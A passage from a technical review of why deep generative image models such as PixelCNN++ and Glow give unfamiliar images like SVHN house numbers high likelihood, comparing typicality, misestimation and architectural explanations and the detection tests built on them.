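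Wang and colleagues know of similar concentration results for only two wider classes: log-concave distributions, which have a single peak, and stationary ergodic processes, whose statistics are the same everywhere and can be estimated from one long sequence. A collection of varied photographs belongs to neither class. If half the pictures in a collection take 1 bit per dimension to encode and half take 5, the average is 3, and every picture is 2 bits per dimension away from it.

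Dalal and colleagues tested this idea on single images with PixelCNN++. Besides their one-sided rule, they tried accepting only images whose bits per dimension lay within one or two standard deviations of the CIFAR-10 training average. The table shows the share of images they accepted as CIFAR-10 with each range.

| Images | Within two standard deviations | Within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
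| CIFAR-10, test images | 92.5% | 68% |
| SVHN, test images | 90.9% | 44.9% |
| All black or all white | 0% | 0% |

Both bands reject the black and white squares, which the one-sided rule had accepted. The wider band barely distinguishes house numbers from photographs. The narrower one rejects more than half of the house numbers, but it also rejects a third of the photographs.

The log-likelihoods of photographs also vary far more than the Gaussian ideal predicts. About half of the house numbers lie more than one standard deviation from the CIFAR-10 average, and the two averages are 0.82 bits per dimension apart, so the standard deviation must be near 0.8. For samples from the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian it is about 0.018, roughly forty times smaller. An average house number therefore falls well within the range of individual CIFAR-10 photographs. Averaging over 25 images reduces the standard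 deviation to about 0.16, well below the gap between the two averages, which is why the batch test succeeds where the band fails.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they ranked single images by distance from the median likelihood. For PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.16 to 0.69 but lowered it on CelebA from 0.88 to 0.77. Bomatter and colleagues found that the images a two-sided test ranked as most anomalous were mostly simple photographs from CIFAR-10 itself. When they compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, both the most and the least probable images came from CIFAR-10.

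### Prediction errors as white noise

If pixels are not independent, one can try to transform them into values that are. Wang and colleagues think full independence is too much to expect from an imperfect model trained on limited data, so they look for a sequence that only has to be white noise when the image is familiar. This means that its values are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance one.

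An autoregressive model supplies such a sequence. At each position t, subtract the model's average prediction from the actual colour value, and divide by the typical size of the error:

T_t = (x_t − E[x_t | x_<t]) / s_t

When the images are familiar and the predictions are exact, these errors must be uncorrelated. If we could use the error at one pixel to predict the average error at a later one, the model could have predicted the later pixel better. The method needs only the average of each prediction, which is easier to get right than the whole distribution.

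On an unfamiliar image, the predictions miss some of the structure, and the leftover structure makes the errors resemble each other. Wang and colleagues measure this with the Box–Pierce statistic, a standard tool for time series:

Q = d · Σₗ ρ̂ₗ²

Here d is the number of colour values, and ρ̂ₗ is the correlation between errors l steps apart. If the errors are independent, each term contributes about 1 to Q by chance. When d is 3,072, a correlation of 0.1 at a single distance contributes about 31. Each row has 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a step of 96 leads to the pixel directly below. Wang and colleagues use only multiples of 96. Most other distances would add noise to the statistic but little signal.

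This test can catch images that a typicality test would miss. For example, if the errors alternate between two values and their average square is one, their overall size is typical, so a test of distance from the shell accepts them. But errors two steps apart are identical, so Q is very large.

With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the white-noise test had an AUROC of 0.83 on SVHN. Wang and colleagues conclude that the failure of likelihood tests is not clear evidence of a badly calibrated model. Their conclusion is fair for the model's average predictions, but the white-noise test doesn't use the likelihood, so it can't show whether the high likelihood of SVHN images is correct. The test also worked well with errors from a linear model, which suggests that simple correlations between pixels are enough to tell these datasets apart.

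### One image as 3,072 draws

Bomatter and colleagues applied a related idea to flow-matching models in 2026. These models map every image to a noise vector, and for familiar images the vector's 3,072 entries should behave like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. If the model is accurate, a single familiar image yields the kind of long i.i.d. sequence the classical theorem requires.

Their method computes two statistics from the vector. The first, the Anderson–Darling statistic, compares the sorted entries with a bell curve. For the second, the method splits the vector into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their strengths by the mean. This ratio is one for pure noise, and regular patterns raise it. The method ranks both statistics against those of held-out familiar images and uses whichever rank more strongly suggests an unfamiliar image. The table compares the method's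 AUROCs with those of the two-sided typicality test on single images.

| Training images | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

The noise test also did better than the typicality test on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and snow, averaging 0.85 against 0.69. Choi and colleagues had checked only the length of Glow's vector, and the improvement suggests that much of the useful information lies in how the entries are arranged. The model is still not accurate enough for the theory to hold exactly. Large areas of plain background remain visible in the noise vector even for CIFAR-10 photographs, and the test wrongly flags some of these photographs.

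### Why this set and not another

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. They too use a coin with a 75% chance of heads. The typical set for 100 flips contains sequences with close to 75 heads. If we replace one of them, say 75 heads followed by 25 tails, with all heads, the new set is the same size and slightly more probable, because all heads is more probable than the sequence it replaced. Yet all heads now counts as familiar, and 75 heads followed by 25 tails counts as OOD. If the typical set qualifies because it is small and highly probable, the new set qualifies at least as well. The typical set is special in that its members are almost equally probable, but OOD detection doesn't require that.

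Flagging very probable images causes few false alarms because such images are rare, but the same is true of flagging any rare set of images. Whether flagging the very probable ones helps depends on which unfamiliar images the detector is given. With a FashionMNIST model, it helps detect MNIST digits but not NotMNIST letters.

Zhang and colleagues also object to applying the hypothesis to the true distribution of photographs instead of the model's, because the source of CIFAR-10 would then have to produce images of house numbers occasionally. They explain the successful tests differently. If a model wrongly gives some OOD images too much probability, their likelihoods will be far above the training average, and a two-sided test will detect them. The batch test would give the same results whether or not the model's probabilities for house numbers were correct.

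## The view that the model is wrong where it saw no training images

Zhang and colleagues argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice, and they instead attribute the high likelihood of house numbers to an error in the model. They would not expect to draw a house number from the distribution that produced CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many draws. Its true probability would then be zero, and the high likelihood that PixelCNN++ gives it would be wrong. On this view, flagging images with low likelihoods is a sound rule, and it fails because the model's likelihoods are wrong.

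### Two sources with no image in common

The argument assumes that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, meaning that no image can come from both sources. An exact model of CIFAR-10 would then give every house number a probability of zero and every CIFAR-10 photograph a probability above zero, so the one-sided test would have an AUROC of 1.

Zhang and colleagues call the assumption reasonable but "untestable". None of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, counting the test set, is a house number. This is compatible with house numbers having a probability of zero, but also with 10^(−307), the rough total probability that a model gives to all house numbers, as estimated from the Glow scores. It is also unclear what the true distribution of CIFAR-10 includes beyond the images that its makers collected. A close-up of a lorry door with a number painted on it would be a borderline case. The argument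 can still hold despite such cases, because it only requires the true probability of a house number to be far lower than that of a photograph.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that if the supports overlapped, some images could have come from either source, so no detector could be perfect, even with exact knowledge of both. They find this implausible for such different datasets. This is a weak reason to reject overlap, because the unavoidable errors could be too rare to observe. If the CIFAR-10 source produced a house number once in 10^300 draws, the errors would be about as rare.

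### What the training images can check

Researchers assume that the training images and the held-out test images are independent draws from one source (the i.i.d. assumption), so a good test score cannot rule out errors on other kinds of images. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about theories of generalisation, which mostly cover the case where training and test data share a distribution. Even if CIFAR-10 satisfied the i.i.d. assumption perfectly, a good average score would only measure how well the model does on images like those in CIFAR-10.

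In an autoregressive model, the problem appears in the individual predictions p(x_t | x_<t), each of which depends on a context x_<t. If the source never produces a particular context, the true conditional probability is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero, but the network still outputs a prediction.

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. The team then gave the model openings that broke the order rule, such as "abaa", and its completions still balanced the letters in 43.7% of cases. Two further models, which received extra training to complete such openings well or badly, reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates. The loss on ordinary strings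 therefore did not determine what the models did after openings that broke the order rule.

### A row of eight pixels

A small example shows how a sensible rule can go wrong on an image. Suppose every training image is a row of eight black or white pixels that changes colour exactly once, after the third, fourth or fifth pixel. There are six such rows, each with a probability of 1/6. An entirely black row never occurs.

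A model could predict each pixel from its left neighbour alone. Six of the seven steps in every training row repeat the previous colour, so fitting this model by maximum likelihood gives repetition a probability of 6/7. The table shows the black row step by step, from left to right.

| Pixel | Context | True probability of black | Model's probability of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
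| 2 and 3 | One or two black pixels | 1 | 6/7 |
| 4 | Three black pixels | 2/3 | 6/7 |
| 5 | Four black pixels | 1/2 | 6/7 |
| 6 | Five black pixels | 0 | 6/7 |
| 7 and 8 | Six or seven black pixels | Undefined | 6/7 |

Multiplying the model's probabilities gives the black row a probability of 0.17. Every training row contains one change, which the model gives a probability of 1/7, so each training row gets only 0.028. The model therefore makes the impossible black row six times as probable as any training row.

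The black row becomes impossible at pixel 6. The five black pixels before it do occur in training, so a better network could learn that white must follow them. If that network gave black a probability of 1/100 at pixel 6 and kept the old rule elsewhere, the black row's probability would fall to 0.002, below that of every training row. The training rows provide no correction at pixels 7 and 8, because none of them starts with six black pixels.

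Any image outside the support has a turning point, the first colour value that makes the sequence so far impossible. An exact model gives that value a probability of zero, and no later prediction can make up for it. PixelCNN++ never gives a probability of zero, so the value adds only a finite number of bits. Thousands of colour values may follow, and under PixelCNN++ each value in a house-number image takes on average 0.82 fewer bits than one in a CIFAR-10 photograph. At that rate, about eight values would offset a probability of 1/100 at the turning point.

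Nobody knows where the turning point of a real house number is. A plain strip of wall along the top could equally be the sky in a photograph of an aeroplane. Checking whether the exact context appeared in training helps little, because after a few rows almost every new photograph has a context that no training image shares. The network therefore has to generalise on familiar images too. What it learned from CIFAR-10 also predicts each next pixel of a house number well, but the product of these predictions is a poor estimate of how often CIFAR-10 would contain a house number.

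### Missing and misplaced probability

Maximum likelihood does little to discourage this kind of error. If the model gives zero probability to an image that the source can produce, the KL divergence is infinite. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this penalty leads a model to give nonzero probability to a broad range of sequences, which also lets it generate valid sequences that are not in its training data.

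The divergence is an average over images from the source, so probability on other images has no term of its own. Such probability matters only because it leaves less for the source's images. If S is the support of the source and p(S) the model's total probability on it, the divergence splits exactly:

KL(p* ‖ p) = KL(p* ‖ p restricted to S) + log₂ [1 / p(S)]

"Restricted" means that the model's probabilities on S are scaled up to sum to one. *Parity Supervision as a Driver of Generalization in Quantum Generative Modeling* (2026) calls the last term support leakage. This term is 0.15 bits per image for a model with 10% of its probability outside the source and 1 bit for a model with half outside, while a photograph takes thousands of bits to encode. By contrast, if the model made one photograph in a hundred 2^10,000 times too improbable, the average number of bits per image would rise by 100.

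The leakage term also doesn't depend on where the misplaced probability goes. *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (2019) points out that maximum likelihood measures only how much probability leaves the training data. A leak too small to spoil the generated samples can still give images of house numbers higher likelihood than photographs.

Kirichenko and colleagues prove a related result for densities. For any model with bounded density, any finite training set and any finite set of OOD images, there is another distribution with the same density at every training image and arbitrarily high density at every OOD image. They construct it by drawing a ball around each training image, small enough that all the balls together hold at most half the probability. They keep the density inside the balls unchanged and move the remaining probability into tiny regions around the OOD images.

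That distribution would be useless in practice because it gives most new photographs a density of zero, which a held-out test set would reveal. An equal mixture of the original model and a distribution concentrated on house numbers would pass that test, because it adds at most one bit to the negative log-likelihood of any photograph, old or new.

These results explain how a model can give too much probability to images of house numbers and still score well. They don't explain why the error favours house numbers over random noise, since the mathematics would allow either. Something else must determine where the misplaced probability goes, and the obvious candidates are the network's structure and the details of its training.

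### Changing the architecture

The training set has little influence on how Glow ranks images. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow networks separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection from the web. The likelihoods from any two of these networks had a rank correlation above 0.96. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* reports that Glow models trained on a single photograph still ranked the CIFAR-10 test images much like the fully trained model, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two stages of training.

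When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced convolutions with fully connected layers, the correlation between networks trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST fell from 0.85 to −0.2. The fully connected network detected digits much better than the convolutional Glow but fitted clothes much worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of convolution, because the researchers also cut the number of steps at each scale from 32 to 8 and left some layers at their random starting values.

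Kirichenko and colleagues made smaller changes to RealNVP. An ordinary RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 0.108 on MNIST. To keep its layers from relying on immediately neighbouring pixels, the researchers replaced the checkerboard pattern and had each layer predict one half of the image from the other. This improved the ranking, but MNIST digits still had higher likelihood on average than FashionMNIST images. The layers bypassed the restriction because one stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next used it to reconstruct the top half, even for digits.

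To make this harder, they divided the image into quarters and had each layer change one quarter using only the previous quarter. Information then has to pass through several layers before it can help predict the quarter it came from. With this pattern, clothes had higher average likelihood than digits. On CelebA, the change nearly closed the gap, but house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces.

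Their other change was to add a bottleneck, a narrow layer that limits how much detail the network can copy from the visible pixels when it predicts the hidden ones. Bottlenecks of 100, 50 and 10 numbers all reversed the ranking of clothes and digits, and the two narrower ones separated them better. Narrowing the bottleneck barely changed the likelihood of the clothes. House numbers again got slightly higher likelihood than faces.

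Architecture therefore affects which images outside the training data score high, but switching from one standard design to another may not be enough to solve the problem. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* found a correlation of 0.75 between the rankings of CIFAR-10 test images by PixelCNN++, which uses convolutions, and iGPT, which is a transformer.

### Training with example outliers

The objective can be changed as well. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks and colleagues took a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for two more epochs (passes through the data) with examples of other images. The examples came from 80 Million Tiny Images, with all CIFAR images removed. For a CIFAR-10 image x and an outlier x′, the added loss is

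max{0, N + NLL(x) − NLL(x′)}

where NLL is the negative log-likelihood and N the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the outlier's negative log-likelihood is higher by at least one unit per pixel. The table gives AUROCs before and after, for kinds of images that were not used as outliers.

| OOD images | Ordinary training | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 |
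| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| Two-valued noise | 0.442 | 0.565 |
| Average of all eight sources | 0.658 | 0.837 |

The detector improves a lot on house numbers but is still poor. A threshold that flags 95% of the house numbers would also flag 86.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs, down from 98.8%.

Schirrmeister and colleagues got better results with Glow and a different loss. They trained one Glow, the general model, on a million of the tiny images and another on CIFAR-10. The loss penalises the CIFAR-10 model when it gives a tiny image a high likelihood relative to the general model. The table compares AUROCs for the CIFAR-10 model's plain likelihood under this loss and under their own version of the margin loss. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

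| OOD images | No outliers | Margin loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.842 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.723 | 0.849 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.820 | 0.949 |

During this training, the computed log-likelihood of some outliers reached minus infinity, and the team had to drop those images to keep the calculation stable. The team had expected such values, since an outlier should ideally have a likelihood of zero.

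Neither experiment shows how much fit to the training source a model must give up. Zhang and colleagues measured this for PixelCNN++ by training it to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST images while lowering that of MNIST digits. They trained five networks this way and five in the ordinary way.

| Training | Log-likelihood of new FashionMNIST images | AUROC on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −1550 ± 6 | 0.097 ± 0.004 |
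| Digits pushed down | −1562 ± 7 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |

A loss of 12 in natural-log units is about 17 bits per image, or 0.02 bits per dimension. With that loss, the AUROC rose from far below chance to perfect. PixelCNN++ can therefore fit images of clothes almost as well as before while giving digits low likelihood, but ordinary training doesn't find that solution. This is a problem for the strong version of the simplicity view, that any model that fits the training images well must give simpler images high likelihood.

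The result does not prove that the true probability of a digit is zero, because the added objective would lower the likelihood the model gives digits whatever their true probability. If the source produced digits extremely rarely, this would barely change the score on new images of clothes. To check the premise, researchers need a source whose probabilities they know, such as a trained model that generates the training images for another.

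This kind of training also needs examples of what the detector should catch, or of something similar. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP, a flow model, on pairs of datasets, raising the likelihood of one and lowering that of the other until it fell below a threshold. This separated every pair they tried. But a flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA's faces still gave SVHN's house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 photographs, and one trained to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN still gave faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 photographs.

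A varied collection of outliers carries over better to other unfamiliar images, as the tests with tiny images show, but the choice of collection matters. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training images with added Gaussian noise were not useful outliers for complex datasets. They also varied how many CIFAR-100 classes supplied the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Average precision, a detection measure that accounts for how rare OOD images are, rose from 78.5% with 10 classes to 85.1% with 30, and barely improved after that. The collection's size mattered less than its variety, and 50,000 of the tiny images worked almost as well as the full collection.

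## What good samples show about the likelihood

A PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to photographs of animals and vehicles, yet it never seems to generate a house number. Each house-number image can have a high likelihood while all of them together have a negligible total probability, as in the thin regions that Kamkari and colleagues describe. How often these images appear among the samples depends only on that total.

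### A leak too small to see

Zhang and colleagues work this out for an imaginary source that produces one million different images, each with a probability of 10^(−6). Another 10,000 images are OOD and have a true probability of zero. Suppose a model gets everything right except that it moves 1% of the probability to the OOD images, taking it evenly from the first group and spreading it evenly over the second:

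each in-distribution image: 0.99 / 1,000,000 = 0.99 × 10^(−6)

each OOD image: 0.01 / 10,000 = 1.00 × 10^(−6)

Every OOD image is now more probable than every in-distribution image, so the one-sided test has an AUROC of 0. But the average log-likelihood of new in-distribution images has fallen only from −13.8155 to about −13.8255 nats. With fewer OOD images, an even smaller leak is enough to produce the same AUROC. The last column gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one OOD image.

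| OOD images | Leaked probability | Average log-likelihood | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | −13.8255 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −13.8165 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | −13.8156 | 30,000 |

In this example the OOD images win by 1% or less, whereas PixelCNN++ makes an average house number about 2^2500 times as probable as an average photograph. Treat both sources as uniform, with N in-distribution and M OOD images. To make each OOD image R times as probable as each in-distribution image, the leak ε must satisfy

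ε / (1 − ε) = R · M / N

The model therefore gives house-number images little total probability only if photographs outnumber them by much more than 2^2500 to one. Spread over an image's 3,072 colour values, that ratio comes to about 1.8 times as many options for each value. Zhang and colleagues think such differences are plausible, because far more combinations of pixels produce a texture than a smooth surface. In the extreme case, there are only 256³ single-colour squares, or about 17 million, because the first pixel determines all the others, while there are 256^3072 possible images of random noise. They admit that the difference is hard to establish for real datasets.

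Samples without house numbers only put an upper limit on the total probability the model gives to house-number images. If 10,000 samples contain none, that total is probably below 0.03%. The 2018 Glow scores suggested a total of roughly 10^(−307), which is far too small to detect by sampling.

The absence of house numbers from the model's samples also can't show whether typicality or misestimation explains their high likelihood. Choi, Nalisnick, Wang and their colleagues use similar reasoning to describe the true distribution of photographs, while Zhang and colleagues use it to describe an error in the model. The calculation is the same whether or not the model is right to assign that probability to house numbers.

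Sampling from an autoregressive model also leaves many of its predictions untested. PixelCNN++ draws each pixel based on the pixels it has already generated, so its predictions for the lower half of a house number affect a sample only if it has already drawn the upper half. Scoring an image of a house number uses all of those predictions, because the whole image is supplied. Shafaei and colleagues suspected something similar in 2018.

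### A model that generates noise 99% of the time

Poor samples are just as uninformative about the likelihood. Theis and colleagues show this with an argument that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good model p and a terrible one q, such as white noise, and mix them:

m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

Of every hundred samples from m, about 99 are static. But m(x) is never less than 0.01 p(x), so

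ln m(x) ≥ ln p(x) − ln 100

The mixture loses at most 4.61 natural-log units, or 6.6 bits, per image. On a CIFAR-10 photograph this is about 0.002 bits per dimension, too little to show in a score rounded to two decimal places.

The same trick can improve the samples. If q produces training images with noise too faint to see, 99 out of 100 samples look like real photographs, and the log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats. On its own, q would still produce excellent samples but would give new photographs a very poor likelihood.

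The same argument applies to OOD detection, where the quality of a model's samples need not indicate how well it detects unfamiliar images. Suppose p is PixelCNN++ and q gives every possible image the same probability, 2^(−24576). An average photograph has a probability of about 2^(−8970) under PixelCNN++, and an average house number about 2^(−6450), so q adds practically nothing to either image's probability under the mixture. Both log-likelihoods fall by the same 6.6 bits, so the images keep their ranking and the AUROC remains near 0.16. Theis and colleagues make the same point about classification and filling in missing pixels. A given photograph is so much more likely to have come from p than from q that the answer depends almost entirely on p.

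Samples also don't show what a model leaves out. A model that can generate only a tiny fraction of all plausible images will look fine, because nobody can inspect enough samples to notice. Researchers often place samples next to the most similar training images to check for copying, but this catches only the most obvious cases. Theis and colleagues found that shifting a CIFAR-10 image by two pixels could change which training image was closest to it in Euclidean distance, so a model that memorised slightly shifted copies would pass the check.

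### Realistic images with low likelihood

Dalal and colleagues used PixelCNN++ to score realistic images that it had not generated. The images came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. They trained the GAN on CIFAR-10 and describe its samples as visually indistinguishable from real images. Under PixelCNN++, the samples averaged 6.52 bits per dimension, against 2.92 for real test images, which means the model gave the samples a lower likelihood. The difference is about 11,000 bits per image, more than four times the gap between photographs and house numbers, where the unfamiliar images got the higher likelihood.

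Dalal and colleagues also scored samples from different stages of the GAN's training. The inception score, a common measure of picture quality, kept rising while the likelihood stayed roughly constant. They conclude that the likelihood doesn't usefully track how realistic an image looks.

That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't make the low likelihood an error. The GAN is a different source from CIFAR-10, so its images are OOD even if they fool a person. The one-sided test rejected all of them, which counts as a success. A generator can leave invisible traces that a model of fine texture should penalise. For example, with a logistic curve of scale 2, a colour value eight levels from the centre takes 3.8 bits more than one at the centre, which is about the size of the gap. In Kim and Yoon's experiment with Glow, noise of only about 2.5 levels removed the house numbers' advantage.

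If such traces come from the way the generator's layers build an image, they would also explain why the likelihood stayed flat as the pictures improved. Dalal and colleagues did not test for these traces or rule out a more ordinary cause, such as a difference in how the GAN images and the real ones had been scaled or rounded.

Later work makes the artefact explanation more plausible. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, built a detector around a lossless image compressor trained only on real images. Like PixelCNN++, the compressor predicts colour values with mixtures of logistics. It shrinks the image three times by averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, then predicts each finer version mainly from the coarser one. At each level the detector computes

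D = NLL − H

where NLL is the average number of bits the actual values take and H is the number one would expect if the predictions were right. For real images the two should be close. The subtraction corrects for the image's complexity, as in the score of Serrà and colleagues.

With a single score of this kind, the detector reached an AUROC above 0.95 for several image generators, including DALL·E, Midjourney and SDXL. Most of the useful difference appeared at full resolution, in the finest detail. Cozzolino and colleagues used different generators and a corrected score, so their result can't confirm what happened in the 2019 experiment. But it shows that pixel predictions learned from real photographs can be used to detect realistic fakes.

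### Following the likelihood uphill

If high likelihood meant a realistic image, changing an image's pixels to raise its likelihood should make it more realistic. Dalal and colleagues tried this with a PixelCNN++ for MNIST. They started from three real digits, three images of random noise, and a black, a grey and a white square. At each step they computed the gradient of the log-likelihood and changed the pixels in the direction that raised it fastest.

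Every image accumulated noise. The noisy and grey images developed lines that resembled pieces of digits, but never a whole digit. The real digits went from 0.6 bits per dimension to 7 within a few steps but still looked the same.

The ruined digits were far less probable than the originals, so the method failed to increase the likelihood. Its steps were probably too large for a likelihood that changes so steeply. For example, if a black background pixel's logistic is centred at −5 with a scale of 0.5, the value 0 takes almost no bits, while the value 1 takes about 16. A small step away from black can therefore lower the likelihood sharply, and it also changes the context for every later pixel.

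Dalal and colleagues also argue that a powerful model puts nearly all its probability on a thin surface containing the data, which leaves the gradient at zero almost everywhere else. This explanation fits an idealised model better than it fits PixelCNN++. Far from the centre of a logistic curve, the log-probability falls almost linearly, at a rate of about 1/s, where s is the curve's scale. A narrow curve has a small s, so the gradient there is large, which is consistent with overshooting.

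They ran the test because they wanted to use the likelihood to train networks that turn coloured digits into ordinary MNIST digits and back. During training, the translated images improved from about 8 bits per dimension to 3, but real test digits take about 0.8. The outputs were patterns of lines, and the networks apparently used faint detail to store the information needed to translate back. Even when the networks started from a working translation, training on the likelihood added faint lines to the background. This is a problem for using PixelCNN++ as a training signal, but it is weaker evidence about which images the model rates highest, because training never produced images that scored as well as real digits.

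Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, had much more success finding high-likelihood images with diffusion models. These models usually add randomness at each step as they turn noise into a picture. The researchers stopped adding it partway and followed a fixed path from there. For Gaussian data, this path ends at the most probable clean image that could have produced the noisy one. For photographs, it ends at an approximation of that image. On CIFAR-10, none of the 512 ordinary samples they used for comparison had a higher likelihood than the images found this way.

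The high-likelihood images were not realistic. They were almost blank when the fixed path started from heavy noise, cartoon-like when it started from moderate noise, and blurry when it started from light noise. The training sets contained no cartoons, and ordinary sampling never returned such images in practice. Blurring a real face photograph always raised its likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across face images blurred by different amounts, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how well each image compressed as a PNG file.

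A modern model that isn't autoregressive can therefore produce good samples and still give very high likelihoods to unrealistic images. Those likelihoods may still be correct, because the true density of face photographs could also be highest at a blurred face, just as a high-dimensional Gaussian is densest at its centre even though almost no samples fall near it.

### Whether better models detect better

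In *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, Just and Ghosal (2019) tested whether models with better likelihoods are also better at detecting unfamiliar images. They trained four density models on FashionMNIST and tested them on MNIST. Two were masked autoregressive flows, which stack several autoregressive models, one was a block neural autoregressive flow, a more flexible relative, and one was a plain multivariate Gaussian. The table gives average log-likelihoods, where higher means more probable.

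| Model | Parameters | New clothes | Digits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.3 million | 294 | −31 | 0.865 |
| Masked flow, small | 1.1 million | 613 | −517 | 0.918 |
| Masked flow, large | 34.6 million | 1,749 | 1,267 | 0.735 |
| Block flow | 44.4 million | 1,906 | 1,943 | 0.50 |

The block flow models clothes best but is useless as a detector, while the small masked flow models them much less well and detects digits best. Four models and one pair of datasets are too few to establish Just and Ghosal's claim that likelihood and detection performance are unrelated, but they do show that a better likelihood doesn't always improve detection. Their CIFAR-10 results are harder to use because every model they tested, including a Gaussian, separated CIFAR-10 perfectly from SVHN, whereas the Gaussian of Wang and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.02 on the same pair.

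Zhang and colleagues found another counterexample in an experiment where they knew the true density, because they used a published Glow model as the source of the data. They drew 40,000 images from it and deliberately undertrained a second Glow on them. The second model fit new images from the source worse, averaging 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the source. Yet it was better at distinguishing CelebA faces from the source's images, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96 for the true density. Undertraining had reduced the likelihood of the faces more than that of the familiar images.

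Better samples don't guarantee better detection. Mixing noise or copied photographs into a model's output changes nearly every sample but not how the model ranks images by likelihood. Improving a model can help in particular cases, but the probability that matters for detection may be too small to noticeably affect the average score or show up in a page of samples.

### Where the likelihood has been checked

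The model's likelihoods are best tested on new images from the training source. Held-out images measure the average log-likelihood on such images, and a simple inequality limits how often the model can greatly overestimate an image's probability. Let p(x) be the probability the model gives to image x, and p*(x) its true probability under the source. Averaged over images from the source, the ratio p(x)/p*(x) equals the total probability the model gives to images the source can produce, which can't exceed one. So the chance that a new photograph gets at least 1,000 times its true probability is at most 1 in 1,000. A factor of 1,000 is about 10 bits, out of nearly 9,000 for an average photograph. Almost all large errors on these images must therefore be underestimates, and the held-out score limits those only on average.

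Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, checked the probabilities of individual photographs more directly. They used a method related to diffusion to train two density models on separate halves of a set of 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs. With 10 training images each, the models gave the same photograph very different probabilities. With 100,000 each, they agreed closely on every image, although each had been trained on only half of them. The most probable images needed the most training data before the models agreed. The two models could still share the same error, as Guth and colleagues point out. Five separately trained Glow models also agreed that house numbers were highly probable.

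The inequality is reversed for the model's own samples. The ratio p*(x)/p(x) averages at most one over samples from p, so a sample's true probability is very rarely much higher than the model's, though it may be far lower or even zero. Looking at samples can reveal this if the mistake is visible and common enough to appear. Scoring them is another check, because an exact model would give its own samples and new data the same average score. The large masked flow of Just and Ghosal averaged 1,978 on its samples and 1,749 on new clothes, so it was noticeably inexact.

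Neither inequality constrains the likelihood of images that almost never come from the source or the model, such as house numbers under a model of CIFAR-10. The likelihood of such images can be far too high or far too low without affecting the held-out score or the samples. Guth and colleagues give the example of a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, whose density is known and whose samples lie on two separate shells. A network trained to predict the slope of the log-density was accurate on the shells but not in the empty space between them, so it got the relative density of the two shells wrong.

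Some researchers nevertheless use likelihoods far beyond the data on which they have been checked. *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (2023) needs accurate probabilities "at arbitrary points", and relies on PixelCNN++ partly because of its low negative log-likelihood on test images. That score supports using the model for new CIFAR-10 photographs, but not for arbitrary images. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) uses a density model trained on ImageNet photographs more modestly. It compares collections of synthetic images by the average and spread of their scores, and calls the result a "coarse diagnostic". This comparison requires the scores to be consistent, but not to be accurate probabilities.

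## Would an exact model of the training data solve the problem?

Researchers disagree most about what would happen if training succeeded completely. Suppose someone had the exact distribution behind CIFAR-10 and flagged every image whose probability fell below a threshold. On the misestimation view, this would catch every image of a house number, because the true probability of such an image is zero. On the typicality view, it could still fail. Le Lan and Dinh also think it could fail, for a reason that applies even to one-dimensional data.

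### Re-ranking points by changing coordinates

A density is probability per unit of length (or volume), so it depends on the scale of measurement. Let x be a waiting time with density e^(−x), so that short waits have the highest density. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, points out that if we record y = e^(−x) instead, all values become equally dense. Recording z = e^(−2x) goes further and reverses the order. For an invertible change of coordinates f, the rule is

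p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

where |f′(x)| is the factor by which f stretches the line near x. For z this factor is 2e^(−2x), so the new density is e^x / 2.

| Waiting time x | Density of x | Density of y = e^(−x) | Density of z = e^(−2x) |
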